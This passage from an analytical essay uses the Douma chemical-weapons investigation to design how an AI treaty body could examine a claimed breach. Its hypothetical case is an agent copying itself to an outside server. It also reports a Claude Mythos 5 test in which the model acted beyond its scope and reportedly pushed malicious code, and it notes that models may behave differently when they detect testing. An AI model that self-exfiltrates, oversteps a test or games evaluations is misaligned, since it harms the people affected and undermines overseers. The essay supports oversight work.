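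### An imaginary case: was the server real?

Suppose a treaty forbids developers to keep using an AI agent that has copied itself, without permission, to computers outside their control. An engineer gives the treaty's investigators 40 log entries from a test in March. The entries appear to show an agent copying itself to a rented server, after which the company kept using the agent for two months. The company replies that the server was part of a simulation. As in the argument over staging in Douma, the dispute is about whether an apparent breach was real.

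#### Taking custody

The investigators would ask the company to preserve the exact model, its instructions and tools, its safeguard settings and the complete logs from the weeks around the test. They would hash all of this immediately and give copies of the hashes to the company and its government. They would also contact the firm that rents out the server, because its billing and traffic records could show whether the machine existed and are outside the company's control.

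The Douma case suggests that investigators should take custody of the physical evidence before anyone argues about anything else. OPCW investigators were able to re-examine the Kafr Zeita cylinder, which the OPCW had kept, but not the Douma cylinders, which Syria had kept.

But a stored cylinder is of little use to a thief, while stolen weights are a complete working copy of the model. Moving the weights to an international vault might therefore create a worse danger than the breach. Keeping them in a sealed computer on the company's premises, which neither side could open alone, would reduce the risk of theft, but the accused would still control the building, as Syria controlled Douma. If somebody destroyed the files, the hashes could not restore them, although they would reveal whether the files had been swapped.

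As with the piece of concrete that an unnamed third party gave the OPCW, nobody outside the investigation can tell who handled the engineer's entries first. This matters much less if the server firm's records show the same transfers at the same times.

#### Duplicate testing

Two teams would then test the preserved model separately. They would agree beforehand on what counts as copying, because laboratories cannot confirm each other's results if they look for different things, as happened with some of the Douma samples. Each team would also receive two control models, one trained to copy itself and one unable to, without knowing which was which. A team that failed to detect copying in the first or reported it in the second would lose credibility, just as a designated laboratory does when it fails on a control sample.

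An AI model can behave differently from one run to the next, so a laboratory trying to reproduce a breach may need many runs to see it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test, affecting real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If every run had the same chance, a second laboratory that tried ten runs would still have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a laboratory would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

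These figures also assume that the second laboratory reproduces the original conditions. AISI had switched on internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so a tester who changed either setting would be running a different experiment.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that later models behaved better, but that the two organisations disagreed about why. The possible explanations were better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Unlike a chemical sample, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, so a clean result is weaker evidence for a model.

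Even a perfect test would show only what the model can do or tends to do, not what happened in March. To establish that, the investigators would need the logs and the server firm's records. The Douma drop trials had the same limit, since they could show what a falling cylinder does to concrete but not that one fell.

#### Hearing the accused

The accused company should know the charge and the main evidence, and have time to answer before the body publishes anything. If the server was simulated, the company's engineers are best able to prove it. The company's government also needs a hearing, because the parties to a treaty are countries.

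The accused should not be able to change a finding in secret. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report, it published both its original review and an updated one that took account of planned changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. In the original, METR (2026) pointed out, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report had not shown this. A treaty body could likewise publish both its draft and final conclusions, so that readers could see what the accused had persuaded it to change.

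Protecting the engineer would be harder than protecting a witness from Douma. Tens of thousands of people lived in Douma, but perhaps only five people could open those logs, so a date or a file name might be enough to identify the source. Instead of showing the engineer's 40 entries, the investigators could rely on records of the same events in the company's full logs, but only if the company had preserved them.

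An AI treaty would also need a rule for refusals to cooperate. If an AI body followed the IIT in drawing no inference from a refusal, a developer that held nearly all the evidence might do best to hand over none of it. The treaty could require developers to keep certain logs and let the body make a separate finding of non-cooperation if they were missing. Treating a refusal as proof of the breach would go too far, since the company might be protecting trade secrets.

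#### Recording dissent

Suppose one of the six investigators thinks the server was probably simulated, because its replies came back faster than a real connection would allow. Her colleagues think the company's clock was wrong.

There is a strong case for publishing a short summary of her objection with her colleagues' reply. Readers who know about the timing problem can judge how much confidence the finding deserves. Her colleagues would also have to answer her instead of just outvoting her. If her memo leaked, the public would already have their reply. The OPCW had published no such reply when Henderson's assessment leaked, and its silence about the German toxicologists' advice made it look as if it was covering up a reasonable scientific doubt.

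There are also serious arguments against publishing objections and replies. The company's government could quote the objection and ignore the reply. Readers might think a single dissenter represented half the team. Investigators might weaken a conclusion to avoid a published split, or speak less freely if they expected the press to report their doubts. A developer or government with a friend on the team could use the rule to get an objection published whenever it wanted one.

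The summary could also expose the source. If only the engineer could have supplied the timing data, a sentence about timing would identify the engineer even with names removed.

On balance, publishing a summary of each dissent seems better as the default. A government that wants to attack a finding can do so without a published dissent, but readers have few other ways to learn that the experts disagreed. Someone outside the team should check each summary for clues to a source, and the reply should appear next to the objection. If even a vague summary would endanger someone, the body could disclose that an investigator dissented on a point that affects the conclusion, and give the details only to cleared reviewers. This is only an inference from Douma, because the OPCW never published the dissent and nobody knows whether publishing it would have calmed the dispute or started it sooner.

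The disagreement between Anthropic and AISI is a little encouraging, since both published their views of the same incident and neither had to reveal a vulnerable source. But they were not arguing about a treaty breach, and no government had a reason to exploit their disagreement.

#### Tiered disclosure

The public could see the charge, the methods, the number of test runs, the results on the control models and the main reasons for the finding. A small group of cleared reviewers could see the logs and test the model. Member governments could receive more than the public but less than the reviewers.

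The OPCW's redacted annex, which gave all member states the names missing from the public text, is a poor model for this middle tier. Commanders' names are fairly harmless in the hands of 193 governments, but a working method for making an AI agent escape its test environment would be dangerous, and the accused developer's rivals might get it from one of those governments. It would be safer to let experts from several countries, including one chosen by the accused government, inspect such material in a secure room.

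METR's practice is more useful for the public tier. Besides stating that Anthropic had made redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The OPCW could have done something similar for the three engineering studies on Douma by naming the assumptions that mattered most and saying why it could not publish each one.

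Readers of such statements still have to trust that the evaluator described the gaps fairly. Who decides what to remove also matters. Anthropic chose the redactions in the November assessment, and its wish to keep secrets from competitors may be reasonable for a company that let an evaluator in voluntarily. In a treaty case, the accused should be able to request redactions but not impose them. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) read non-public material and assessed the company's redactions as well as its argument. An outside reviewer could do the same for a treaty body and look for cases where secrecy protects only the accused or the investigators.

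#### Later review

Finally, the body would set a date for another team to re-examine the case, perhaps after two years. By then, a trade secret might have lost its value, the engineer might have changed jobs and agreed to be named, and researchers might have better methods for checking whether a model has detected that it is being tested. The new team could use the preserved weights to apply those methods to the same model.

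The body should set the date in advance, because even Assad's fall has not led to any public re-examination of the Douma finding. An organisation has little reason to reopen its own finding, and its critics may prefer to keep their grievance rather than have the question answered.

A stored model might also be hard to run again, because it may need old software, particular chips and outside websites that have since changed. The investigators would have to preserve a working copy of the whole test environment, including recorded responses from any outside services. Even then, a later team could repeat the March test but not recreate everything that happened around it. For example, if the server firm had since deleted its records, the team might not be able to determine whether the server was real.
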